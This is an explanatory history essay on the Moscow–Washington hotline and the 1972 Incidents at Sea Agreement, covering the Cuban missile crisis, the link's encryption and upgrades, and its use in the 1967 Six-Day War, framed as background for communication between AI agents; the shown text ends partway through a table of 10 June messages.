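# The Moscow–Washington Hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement: How They Worked and What They Offer for Communication Between AI Agents

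## What danger were the hotline and the naval agreement meant to reduce?

The Moscow–Washington hotline is a direct communications link between the leaders of the United States and Russia (until 1991, the Soviet Union). It went into service on 30 August 1963 as a text link and has never been the red telephone shown in films. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA, signed by the same two countries in 1972, covers how their warships and military aircraft behave when they meet on or over the high seas. Both date from the Cold War, when each side was building the means to destroy the other. They removed no weapons but were meant to make it less likely that the two countries would go to war by mistake.

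The hotline came first, as a result of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island, a blockade he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. For several days the two men bargained under the threat of nuclear war and did much of it by letter.

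### How the two leaders reached each other in October 1962

A messenger carried a letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff translated it and turned it into a telegram. They sent the telegram in sections to the State Department in Washington, which passed it to the White House. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, the security scholar Steven Miller (2020) describes the exchange as slow, awkward and sometimes confused, and blames "ponderous diplomatic channels".

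Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about eleven and a half hours to reach the White House. According to the heading on the embassy's telegram, reproduced with the text of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger delivered the letter at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, and the White House had it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, with Moscow seven hours ahead. Some popular accounts say it took nearly twelve hours, which fits these times, while others say six.

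| Stage | Moscow time | Washington time | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger delivers the letter to the embassy | 4:43 p.m. | 9:43 a.m. | – |
| Hour on the embassy's telegram | 7:00 p.m. | 12 noon | 2 h 17 min |
| First section reaches the State Department | 1:00 a.m. | 6:00 p.m. | 8 h 17 min |
| Last section reaches the State Department | 4:00 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. | 11 h 17 min |
| White House receives the letter | 4:15 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |

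So "nearly twelve hours" is correct for the complete letter. The usual figure of six hours for a typical diplomatic message is too low for this one, although it matches the time from the hour on the telegram to the arrival of the first section. Translation caused less of the delay than coding, sending and decoding, which took about four-fifths of the time if the hour on the telegram is roughly when the translators finished.

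The letter was also hard to interpret. The JFK Library summarizes it as a long, rambling offer to remove the missiles if Kennedy lifted the quarantine and promised not to invade Cuba, but Khrushchev's wording was less explicit. He wrote that after such a promise Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists, and that the question of destroying the weapons "would look different". On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered, a second letter arrived with another condition, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

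Kennedy's advisers now had two offers that did not match and no quick way to ask which one stood. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, complained that day that the long letter contradicted what Khrushchev had told U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, and he wanted to know which had come first. His colleagues had to work out the order from delivery times and time zones. A faster link would have spared them that work and let them ask Khrushchev why he had raised his terms, though it would not have guaranteed an answer. Miller describes them making decisions based on speculation about Moscow's intentions.

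Both governments went around the official channel when they could. On 26 October Aleksandr Fomin, a counselor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, to meet him urgently for lunch, and the two discussed terms for a settlement. When Scali came back that evening with an encouraging answer, Fomin asked several times whether it really came from high up. He had reason to ask, since a reporter has no authority to speak for a president. Fomin was a KGB officer whose real name was Feklisov. A Wilson Center bulletin on the crisis covers his later dispute with Scali over which of them had made the offer.

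Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, was a better-placed go-between. By his own account, which the National Security Archive reprints, he telephoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at about 7:15 on the evening of 27 October and met him half an hour later. Georgi Bolshakov, another Soviet official in Washington, had carried confidential messages before the crisis, but Dobrynin (1962) noted in early November that Bolshakov and Kennedy had stopped meeting.

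The fastest route was the radio. On 28 October, Kennedy (1962) replied to a message that Khrushchev had broadcast, explaining in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that the official text had not yet reached him. The White House released the reply publicly at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time marked on the telegram that carried it to Moscow. Broadcasting was faster but not private, so each leader was now bargaining in front of his allies, his generals and the public.

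### The fear of a war that neither side wanted

Slow messages were dangerous because the armed forces kept moving while the leaders waited. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes three incidents from 27 October alone. Troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, ran out of fuel and glided home to Alaska. Hours after the shooting, the US Navy used grenade-sized depth charges to force a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. The next day, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the Soviet side could not easily have mistaken the stray U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

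The hotline and the naval agreement were meant to reduce the danger of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent through accident, misreading or haste, though neither side wanted that outcome. The worst case is an inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett's RAND Corporation paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* defines this more narrowly, as a war that begins when one country misinterprets an event, such as a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction, as a sign of nuclear attack or as a provocation.

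In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev compared the two governments to people pulling on the ends of a knotted rope. The harder both pull, the tighter the knot gets, until even the man who tied it cannot undo it. This can happen without any misunderstanding. Each side may see what the other is doing and still keep pulling, because letting go first looks like defeat.

After the crisis, American officials concentrated on misunderstanding, a danger they thought they could reduce. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis peaked, the United States presented a working paper titled *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication* (UN document ENDC/70) to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva.

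Miller argues that governments easily misconstrue one another's behavior. They see provocation where nobody intended any, and they can take an accident, or one officer's unauthorized act, for a deliberate decision by the other government. In a crisis, such a mistake can bring a rapid and disproportionate response. The drafters therefore warned about "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation". Nobody could promise that aircraft would never stray again, but a government with a quick and trusted way to explain a stray aircraft might stop the other side from responding with force. The paper's remedies included a direct emergency link between the two heads of government.

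Officials had raised the idea of a direct line as early as 1958, without success. This time the Soviet Union accepted, on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. Kennedy publicly explained the reason for the line in a speech at American University on 10 June, ten days before the two governments signed the hotline agreement. He said the two countries shared a deep interest in avoiding war, and that a direct line would help each avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" of the other's actions in a crisis.

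Kennedy had not always been keen on a direct line. At a news conference on 23 July 1962, a reporter asked whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy replied that the problem was not communications but a difference of viewpoint, according to the news digest *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*. The missile crisis seems to have changed his mind about the line, but his earlier answer was reasonable. The two governments disagreed about missiles and Cuba, which no cable could resolve, but a cable could keep a misunderstanding about the movement of ships or planes from adding to the dispute.

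Some strategists hoped the hotline would also help limit or end a war that had already started. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining between enemies Miller draws on heavily, had argued in 1957 that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the limits, and that enemies find it hard to agree on limits once they have stopped talking. He later added that a general war would probably begin reluctantly or by accident, and that stopping it would require some kind of communication. This use of the hotline was never tested, because the two countries never went to war with each other.

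### Close encounters between the fleets

A second source of danger lay at sea. During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a largely coastal force into one that operated across the oceans, and its ships began following American fleets at close range. Ships on both sides cut across each other's bows, aircraft flew low over decks, gunners trained their weapons on the other side in mock attacks, and some of these meetings ended in collisions. Each was an incident in the sense used here, a dangerous encounter that neither government had ordered as an act of war. Khrushchev had worried about something similar during the missile crisis. His *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, the one with the harder terms, opened by welcoming steps to keep American and Soviet vessels apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences". According to a summary of his views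 in The New York Review of Books, the strategist Paul Bracken found trouble of this kind more worrying than the familiar stories of a failed computer chip or a crazed officer. He feared that ships or submarines might be lost because someone concluded, too quickly and wrongly, that an attack was part of a larger plan.

A captain in that position needed to know beforehand what the other ship was likely to do. With the ship bearing down, the captain had minutes at most to decide whether an apparent attack was real. Faster letters between leaders would have done little to help, because the president might learn of the encounter only hours later, if at all.

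The hotline mainly serves crisis management, the steps governments take during a confrontation to keep it from becoming a war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), its great gain was to cut the time for direct contact between the two heads of government from hours to minutes. That helps most when the leaders already know they have a problem. The naval agreement mainly serves crisis prevention, which keeps small incidents from becoming confrontations. Captains and pilots who follow rules fixed in advance should give their leaders fewer problems to discuss. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* makes a similar distinction, describing the hotline as a means of communication and the 1972 agreement as one of several measures that make intentions clearer and help resolve minor but potentially dangerous incidents.

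The division is not strict. A leader can use a hotline to explain a fleet movement before it alarms anyone, which is closer to prevention. And a collision that the naval rules failed to prevent could become the kind of sudden, unexplained event the working paper warned of, and the two leaders would then want the hotline.

Similar problems can arise between AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software or machines. Each agent acts for a principal, which may be a person, company or government. Agents with rival principals can misread one another, as the two fleets could. They can also act and react within seconds, before any principal notices that something is wrong.

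## How did the hotline work, and why did it carry text instead of voice?

The hotline began as a proposal for a telephone line. Thomas Schelling proposed a direct link between the superpowers in 1958, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, by the telecommunications blogger Koop (2012). In an open letter of 20 March 1960, Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, asked President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev for a telephone line, open day and night with interpreters standing by. The letter ended: "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" Thousands of readers joined his campaign. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a US Army War College study (Thacher, 1990), Schelling was working for the Defense Department in 1961 when he took the idea of a direct-dialing link to Henry Owen, a State Department planner, who won over his own director.

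Others in Washington disliked the plan. Some State Department officials feared that the president would deal with Moscow behind their backs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) raised the most careful doubts. The agency's analysts saw one clear use for the link, which was to let a government warn the other if it lost control of a missile or bomber. The other side would probably believe the warning, because an attack was unlikely to begin with a single weapon and a telephone call. Vaguer assurances would be harder to believe, since an attacker could give them too. A leader might also be out of reach, or might not know why his own forces had done what alarmed the other side. And in a crisis each government often wants to keep its rival guessing, so a blunt question over a direct line could make matters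 worse. The analysts also imagined Khrushchev calling every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union.

A text link later eased some of these problems, because a leader could find out what had happened before he replied, but it did nothing to prevent bluffing.

In Geneva, the wider disarmament talks held up the hotline. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, three months before the missile crisis. But the Soviet Union would not separate its offer from a much larger plan for general and complete disarmament. In December 1962, an American working paper offered each measure separately. Moscow accepted the communications link the following April, and the negotiators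 finished in only nineteen sessions, from 6 May to 20 June 1963.

### The terms of the 1963 memorandum

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provided for two terminals with teleprinters, machines that type out text arriving over a wire. A cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki would carry the messages. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, would let the operators coordinate and would carry the messages if the cable failed.

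Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet and a year's spare parts, free of charge. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines for the Moscow terminal. The Soviet Union paid for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable between Washington and London, and they split the cost of the section between Helsinki and London. On the radio circuit, each side paid for what it sent.

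The memorandum's most important provision, in its second paragraph, required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum did not oblige a leader to reply, or define the "time of emergency" for which the two governments intended the link. The Americans had argued in December that nobody needed to list the occasions in advance, and that using the link for other business would not make it less effective.

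Prompt delivery depended on the wiring within each capital. The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had assumed that the line ended at the White House until the first real Soviet message arrived in June 1967. He ordered a quick connection to the White House, which later got its own terminal. The Soviet terminal was supposed to be in the Kremlin, but Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, once told American journalists that it was in the Communist Party headquarters on the other side of Red Square.

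### From one leader to the other

*Hot Line* (1985), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, follows a message from Washington to Moscow. The White House sends the president's text to the Pentagon electronically, by secure telephone, or by hand. The officer in charge of the terminal orders the door locked and calls the White House to confirm that the message is genuine. An operator then types it, in English, into a machine that encodes it. The signal went by cable in 1963, but by 1985 it went by satellite. A matching machine in Moscow decodes the message, and Soviet translators put it into Russian for their leader.

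Soviet messages arrived in Washington in Russian. The duty officer, known as the presidential translator, read each one and decided how urgent it was. If it could not wait, he called the president on a secure line and translated it aloud. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation to the White House and later worked out the official one with State Department linguists.

The original link carried 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, about 3,000 words long, would have taken 45 minutes to send. With translation, a full English text might have reached Kennedy in about three hours, so the hotline would have removed most of the letter's delay.

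The link needed encryption that neither side could break and neither minded sharing. The engineers chose one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as a row of ones and zeros. The encoding machine combines the message with a second tape of random ones and zeros, the key, one position at a time. Where the two digits match it sends 0, and where they differ it sends 1. Engineers call this operation exclusive-or and write it ⊕:

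- The sender computes coded text = message ⊕ key. If the message is 01101 and the key is 11010, the coded text is 10111.
- The receiver, who has an identical key tape, computes message = coded text ⊕ key. Combining 10111 with 11010 gives 01101 again.

An eavesdropper who records 10111 learns only the length of the message. Every possible five-digit message would produce 10111 under some key, and if the key is random, all those keys are equally likely, so more computing power does not help. The method is unbreakable if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never used twice, so the operators destroyed each key tape after use.

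The secrecy depended entirely on the key tapes, so the machine could be an ordinary commercial product, and neither government had to show the other how it protected its own secrets. The first machines came from a Norwegian firm, Standard Telefon og Kabelfabrik, and cost about $1,000 each. A West German model from Siemens replaced them in 1980. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the Soviets insisted on making their own keys, so each side prepared the tapes for the messages it sent. Koop and Crypto Museum both say that couriers took the tapes to the sender's own embassy in the other capital. Under the annex, however, the Soviet embassy in Washington was to collect the American tapes for Moscow, and the American embassy in Moscow was to collect the Soviet tapes for Washington. Either way, each side gave the other only the keys needed to read the messages it sent them.

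A message that decoded into readable Russian had almost certainly come from the Moscow terminal, since an outsider without the tape would have found it very hard to forge one. But successful decoding did not prove that the leader had approved the message. Each government had to trust the other to send only approved messages. The American safeguards were the locked door, the call to the White House and, under a 1985 presidential directive, a rule that two people must take part in releasing any message.

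### Golf rules every two hours

On 30 August 1963 Washington opened the line with a sentence about a quick brown fox that used every letter and numeral on the American keyboard. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sunset there. Operators have tested the link ever since. Washington sends a text every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. By agreement, both avoid politics. The Pentagon has sent the rules of golf and a text about chili, and Moscow has replied with notes on ancient water-lifting machines and seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles.

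The subjects were odd on purpose, so that the text would test the Soviet translators' English as well as the equipment. The translators could not rely on guesswork to translate the rules of a game their country did not play. A successful exchange showed that the circuit was open, the printers worked, the key tapes at the two ends matched, and someone at the far end was awake and paying attention. If the line failed silently, the operators would notice within about two hours, probably long before a leader needed it.

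The tests could not show whether a leader would be reachable or would believe what he read. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) argues that habitually using crisis channels itself builds trust. On the hotline, the operators developed that habit, but the leaders rarely wrote to each other.

### Why the leaders did not talk

Gorkin had wanted a telephone, and films later showed the hotline as a red one. The governments chose text mainly because it gave leaders time before they replied. They could reread a message, consult their advisers and find out what their own forces had been doing, whereas on the telephone they would have had to respond at once.

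Language was another reason. An interpreter on a telephone call has seconds to choose a word, and neither leader can check the choice. On the hotline each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so anyone who doubted a phrase could check the original. Text also removed tone of voice. The Associated Press report mentions the worry that impatience might sound like a threat, or that "a case of heartburn might sound warlike." A printed message gave both governments the same record of what the sender had written, which a conversation through interpreters would not have done.

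Voice was also a technical problem, because in 1963 engineers could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government. Better methods came in the 1970s, but they were national secrets that neither side would have shared with the other.

All this made the hotline poorly suited to bargaining. A question that takes ten seconds to ask by telephone had to be drafted, approved, encoded, sent, translated and discussed, and the answer had to go through the same steps. Neither leader could interrupt the other, or withdraw an offer on hearing him hesitate. Miller points out that ambiguity sometimes helps to end a dispute, because it lets a leader back down without seeming to, and a written record leaves less room for ambiguity. During the missile crisis, a text link would have been better for asking a plain question about Khrushchev's two letters than for negotiating over the missiles in Turkey.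 Kennedy would probably still have sent his brother to do that.

Since about 1990, a separate Direct Voice Link has connected the presidents' offices. They usually schedule calls in advance so that interpreters can attend, and the two governments have agreed to keep the text link for top-level crises. The voice and text links now share a network, which may be why a White House spokeswoman told the Associated Press in 2013, in a story carried by KSL, that the direct link included telephone and e-mail. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held the first video call over the bilateral connection on 7 December 2021.

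### Faster equipment

| Change | Agreed or begun | In service | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleprinters, by cable with radio backup | June 1963 | August 1963 | 66 words a minute |
| Two satellite systems | September 1971 | January 1978 | Less dependence on cables through other countries |
| New printers and cipher machines | – | 1980 | More modern equipment, same speed |
| Fax | July 1984 | 1985–1988 | Maps, charts and handwriting; faster text |
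| Computer network | 2007 | January 2008 | E-mail for messages, chat for operators |

The cable was easy to break. Thacher collects press reports of a Danish bulldozer driver who cut it in April 1965, a manhole fire in Maryland that knocked out a circuit the next month, a Finnish farmer who plowed through it, and a thief who took twenty feet of it without knowing what it was. In 1971 the two governments agreed to move the link to satellites. The United States would provide a circuit through the commercial Intelsat system, and the Soviet Union would provide one through its own Molniya satellites. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, required both governments to keep the old circuits running until the satellite circuits worked and their agencies agreed to retire the old ones. After almost four years of tests,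 they closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

The hotline became very reliable. Cryptolog, an internal magazine of the National Security Agency, reported in December 1983 that the satellite system had been down for 35 minutes that year, or less than 0.01 percent of the time. The two countries counted any interruption longer than five thousandths of a second as a failure. When lightning struck inside the fence of the Maryland ground station in July 1982, technicians had the station working again within seven minutes.

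Speed was still a weakness. Thacher thought that 66 words a minute allowed little more than a preformatted message after something like an accidental launch. He may overstate this, since a 200-word warning takes only three minutes, but the teleprinters could not send a map. When Reagan announced the agreement to add fax, he said it would let the two sides exchange maps and pictures for the first time (Reagan Library, 1984). A government could then mark the position of a stray submarine or aircraft on a chart. Forecasts and later estimates put fax at three to twelve times the speed of the teleprinters.

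Sources give different years for the start of the fax service, mostly because they date it from different events. Thacher says technicians finished installing the machines in the summer of 1985. A White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988) puts the completion of the work in 1986. Operators ran fax and teleprinters side by side until 1988, when they switched off the teleprinters.

The computer network that followed in 2008 carries e-mail almost instantly over two satellite links and a fiber-optic cable. Nearly all the delay now comes from people writing, approving and translating the message, and deciding what to do about it.

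### Agreed occasions and a second channel

On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed to the satellite links, the two governments also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental nuclear firing or similar event. They also promised to give notice of activities the other side might misread, such as certain missile launches, and named the hotline as a way to do so.

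The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide when to send a message. The accidents agreement required them to send messages in some cases, which also made those messages easier to interpret. A government that receives an unexpected notice of a missile test may wonder why its rival sent it. If the rival always gives notice, the message means only that there is a test, and an unannounced launch stands out. The agreement could not guarantee that a government embarrassed by an accident would report it honestly.

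Regular notices did not need a head of government's attention, and in the 1980s reformers looked for a lower-level channel to carry them. William Ury of Harvard proposed permanent crisis control centers in both capitals, with American and Soviet officers working side by side. Reagan endorsed a direct link between the two militaries, but the Soviets declined to discuss it. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a more modest version of Ury's proposal. Each country staffs its own center, and the State Department runs the American one. The centers exchange documents around the clock, and at first they did so by fax over the hotline's satellites.

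The centers opened in April 1988. At first they carried launch notices under the 1971 accidents agreement and notices under the 1972 naval agreement (White House statement, September 1988, Reagan Library). They soon had more to send under new arms treaties. Thacher noted that this was the first dedicated link between the two governments below the level of their leaders, and he took it as a sign that the governments expected lower levels to communicate more often. The new link also allowed the hotline to stay quiet, so that a message on it would still alarm people enough to get their attention.

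### Would the link survive a nuclear war?

Schelling and others had hoped that the hotline would help to limit or stop a war as well as prevent one. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington* (1991) that it could not help to limit or stop a war, because its satellites, ground stations and terminals would not last long enough under attack to keep the two leaderships in touch. A Harvard group had doubted in 1983 that the link would survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Thacher had called the existing systems strictly "pre-attack".

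The high reliability figures measured how well the equipment coped with lightning, wear and power cuts, but Ball's concern was whether it would survive an attack on it or its surroundings. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, an obvious target, although there was a backup inside Raven Rock Mountain. Ball recommended two satellites reserved for the link, mobile ground stations that an enemy would struggle to find, fiber-optic ground cables, and a high-frequency radio circuit in reserve. The governments had given up their original radio circuit thirteen years earlier, when the satellites came into service.

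The 2008 network included a fiber-optic cable, one item on Ball's list. A more direct answer is CATALINK, a design described in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020). Its designers want as few components as possible, from the hardware up, so that less can fail and each government can check that nobody has tampered with the device. They propose it as a supplement to existing hotlines and for countries that have none.

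No one can test whether a hotline better able to survive attack would shorten a nuclear war. *Call Me Maybe*, a review by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence on how well hotlines work even in crises short of war. A surviving hotline would also help only if each side still had a leader with enough control over his forces to make them stop.

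## What happened when leaders used the hotline?

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields, and Jordan and Syria soon joined the fighting. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while Israel looked to the United States for support, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would intervene to save the side it backed from defeat. Over the next six days, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson sent each other 19 messages.

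In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used the hotline. Only the messages from the Six-Day War in June 1967 are readily accessible, so much of what people claim about the hotline is based on that crisis.

Both leaders kept their messages short. Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and American ones 167 in English, so the whole correspondence came to roughly 2,600 words, fewer than Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962. Moscow began every exchange but one. The leaders sent 19 messages: two on 5 June, four on the 6th, two on the 7th, five on the 8th, none on the 9th and six on the 10th. Official counts of 20 also include a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the White House repeated over the line on the first morning.

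### Sorting the messages

Historians disagree about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Traditionalists, as Simon and Simon call them, think the leaders worked for peace throughout, while revisionists think they set out to provoke a war and meant to intervene in a limited way on the Arab side. Simon and Simon reasoned that leaders who wanted peace would have treated the hotline as a rare and precious channel and used it for urgent, constructive messages, while those who wanted tension would have left it silent or used it superficially. They then judged each Soviet message by its content, tone, cordiality and urgency, and placed it on a scale between the two views.

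One weakness of the method is that silence, vagueness and threats all count as signs of an interventionist aim, so almost anything short of model conduct is rated towards that end of the scale. A threat can also be meant to stop a war. Simon and Simon partly concede the problem, concluding that without reliable Soviet documents, it may matter more to study what Soviet conduct led to than to guess at intentions. Their classification is most useful as a record of how differently one government used the hotline within a week.

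### Three weeks of silence and a vague first message

The crisis began on 12 May, when the Soviet leadership passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into the Sinai Peninsula, evicted the United Nations troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Nobody used the hotline. Kosygin and Johnson wrote to each other through their diplomats on 27 and 28 May. Kosygin hinted at a larger war, and Johnson appealed for parallel action but got no answer.

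Simon and Simon fault Moscow for not using the hotline in this case. But Johnson did not use it either, though it could have delivered his appeal to Moscow within minutes.

Kosygin sent the first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, about six hours after the first Israeli strikes. He began by asking whether Johnson was standing by the machine. McNamara, still defense secretary, telephoned the president, who asked what the Soviets would want next, but McNamara did not know. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints their conversation and the hotline messages from State Department papers.

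Kosygin's message, which reached Johnson at 8:15, was mild. He wrote that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting at once, and that he hoped Washington would use its influence on Israel. Johnson's agreement went out at 8:57, more than an hour before the linguists finished their official translation. Text was meant to give leaders time to think, and Johnson took 42 minutes to reply.

The operators nearly caused a misunderstanding of their own. The Americans asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and addressed the president's message that way. Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, was at the Moscow end and later told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Thompson tells the story in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of his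 recollections from November 1968.

Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leaders had drafted Kosygin's first message before the war. He mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Nothing in the message was too urgent for an embassy to deliver later that day. Kosygin had inspected the machine before the war and said that the line might soon be needed, and Soviet officials often wrote statements in advance. On this reading, he was buying time for Arab armies that Moscow thought could still win.

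The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Simon and Simon allow that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread. They also argue that Kosygin had no time to react to Rusk's earlier telegram, which they calculate reached the American embassy only 35 minutes before he left a meeting to go to the machine. But they set Moscow eight hours ahead of Washington, and the difference that summer was seven. If their time for his departure is right, the gap was about an hour and a half. CIA analysts, writing on 9 June, took the first contact as a sign that Moscow wanted peace and planned no confrontation with the United States.

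### A fast line and a slow embassy

On the evening of 5 June, the real bargaining took place in New York. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, offered his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, a Security Council resolution that combined a ceasefire with a "prompt withdrawal" of forces. Fedorenko asked for a break to consult Moscow. It was early morning in Moscow, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had gone home at about three after settling its own position.

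Kosygin's message setting out that position left Moscow at 5:34 a.m. Washington time on 6 June, more than nine hours after the Politburo had finished. A Soviet deputy foreign minister had already spoken of it to an American diplomat as though Kosygin had sent it the night before. Kosygin asked for an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Johnson sent an irritable reply almost five hours later, at 10:21 a.m. He complained about lost time and about the Soviet press, which was accusing the United States of taking part in the war. He also recommended Goldberg's resolution, with its withdrawal clause.

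By the time Johnson's reply arrived, Goldberg and Fedorenko were already meeting again, and Fedorenko heard from Goldberg what Johnson had written. Moscow was so far behind that another deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. These allowed Fedorenko to accept a simple ceasefire if he could not also get a withdrawal, and he accepted one late that afternoon.

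At 6:07 p.m., Kosygin wrote that he had considered Johnson's proposals and wanted a ceasefire "with the withdrawal of troops". Simon and Simon treat this as a redundant notice that Moscow accepted the New York agreement. Thompson, who was with Johnson's advisers in the White House Situation Room, thought Fedorenko had agreed "to a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from". The wording supports Thompson's reading, because the New York resolution had no withdrawal clause. The advisers were surprised and elated. They decided to hold Moscow to what Fedorenko had accepted, though Thompson believed they would probably have agreed to the earlier version, which included a withdrawal.

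So the Soviet Union may have lost a clause it badly wanted because its diplomats could not keep up with its premier. Nathaniel Davis, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that afternoon that the Russians suffered from slower communications and that the delay helped Israel, whose army was still advancing. Simon and Simon conclude that a fast link between leaders loses much of its value if the diplomats beneath them are slow. They also consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, and on 6 June the ambassadors did the negotiating.

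One part of Johnson's bad-tempered message did work. Radio Cairo had claimed that American carrier aircraft were bombing Egypt, and Johnson told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Kosygin could check, because Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June, according to a fleet telegram cited in the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Moscow asked the ships' crews whether American planes had joined the attacks, and they reported that none had. According to Simon and Simon, the charge then disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, and American diplomats went on rebutting an accusation Moscow had already dropped.

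On 7 June the leaders each sent one message. Kosygin complained that Israel was ignoring the ceasefire and asked for another Security Council meeting, which Johnson agreed to.

### The attack on the USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of the crew. The US Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean sent armed aircraft to defend the ship. Soviet observers could see American warplanes flying toward the war zone two days after Cairo had accused the Americans of bombing Egypt.

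Johnson explained over the hotline that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. He added that he hoped Kosygin would tell the proper parties. The message left Washington at 11:17 a.m. and reached Moscow seven minutes later. At 12:20 p.m. Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president. This was the only exchange that Washington began.

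Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, had telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with much the same news at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message went out. Even so, Kosygin first heard of the attack over the hotline. This is a rare case where the two routes can be compared, because both carried much the same news on the same morning.

The message was less accurate than its reputation suggests. Fleet telegrams that the Jewish Virtual Library reprints alongside it show that the commander had authorized his pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship. He had also recalled the strike aircraft at 10:40, well before Johnson told Kosygin that they were on their way. Johnson's advisers may not have known either fact. Kosygin also misunderstood a detail, writing of a "Liberty Type Ship" as though Liberty were a class of vessel. The errors did no harm because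 the main point, that the Americans were not joining the war, was true.

American officials were pleased. Rusk told senators the next day that the government had used the line for its intended purpose, according to the transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. Thompson thought it had made a big impression on the Russians.

### The threat of 10 June

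Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action. Israel had invaded Syria's Golan Heights on 9 June, and Moscow feared that the Israeli army would go on to Damascus. The Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel on the morning of the 10th. About two hours later Kosygin wrote to Johnson that if the fighting did not stop within hours, Moscow would take an "independent decision" that might lead to a clash between the two powers and a "grave catastrophe". He added that the Soviet Union would warn Israel that Moscow was ready to take necessary actions, "including military".

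This message was one of six in little more than three hours, according to the times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Washington time sent | Sender | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Make Israel stop within hours, or we may act |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Israel has promised to stop; please press Syria |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is still attacking toward Damascus |
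| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel denies that; have you pressed Syria? |
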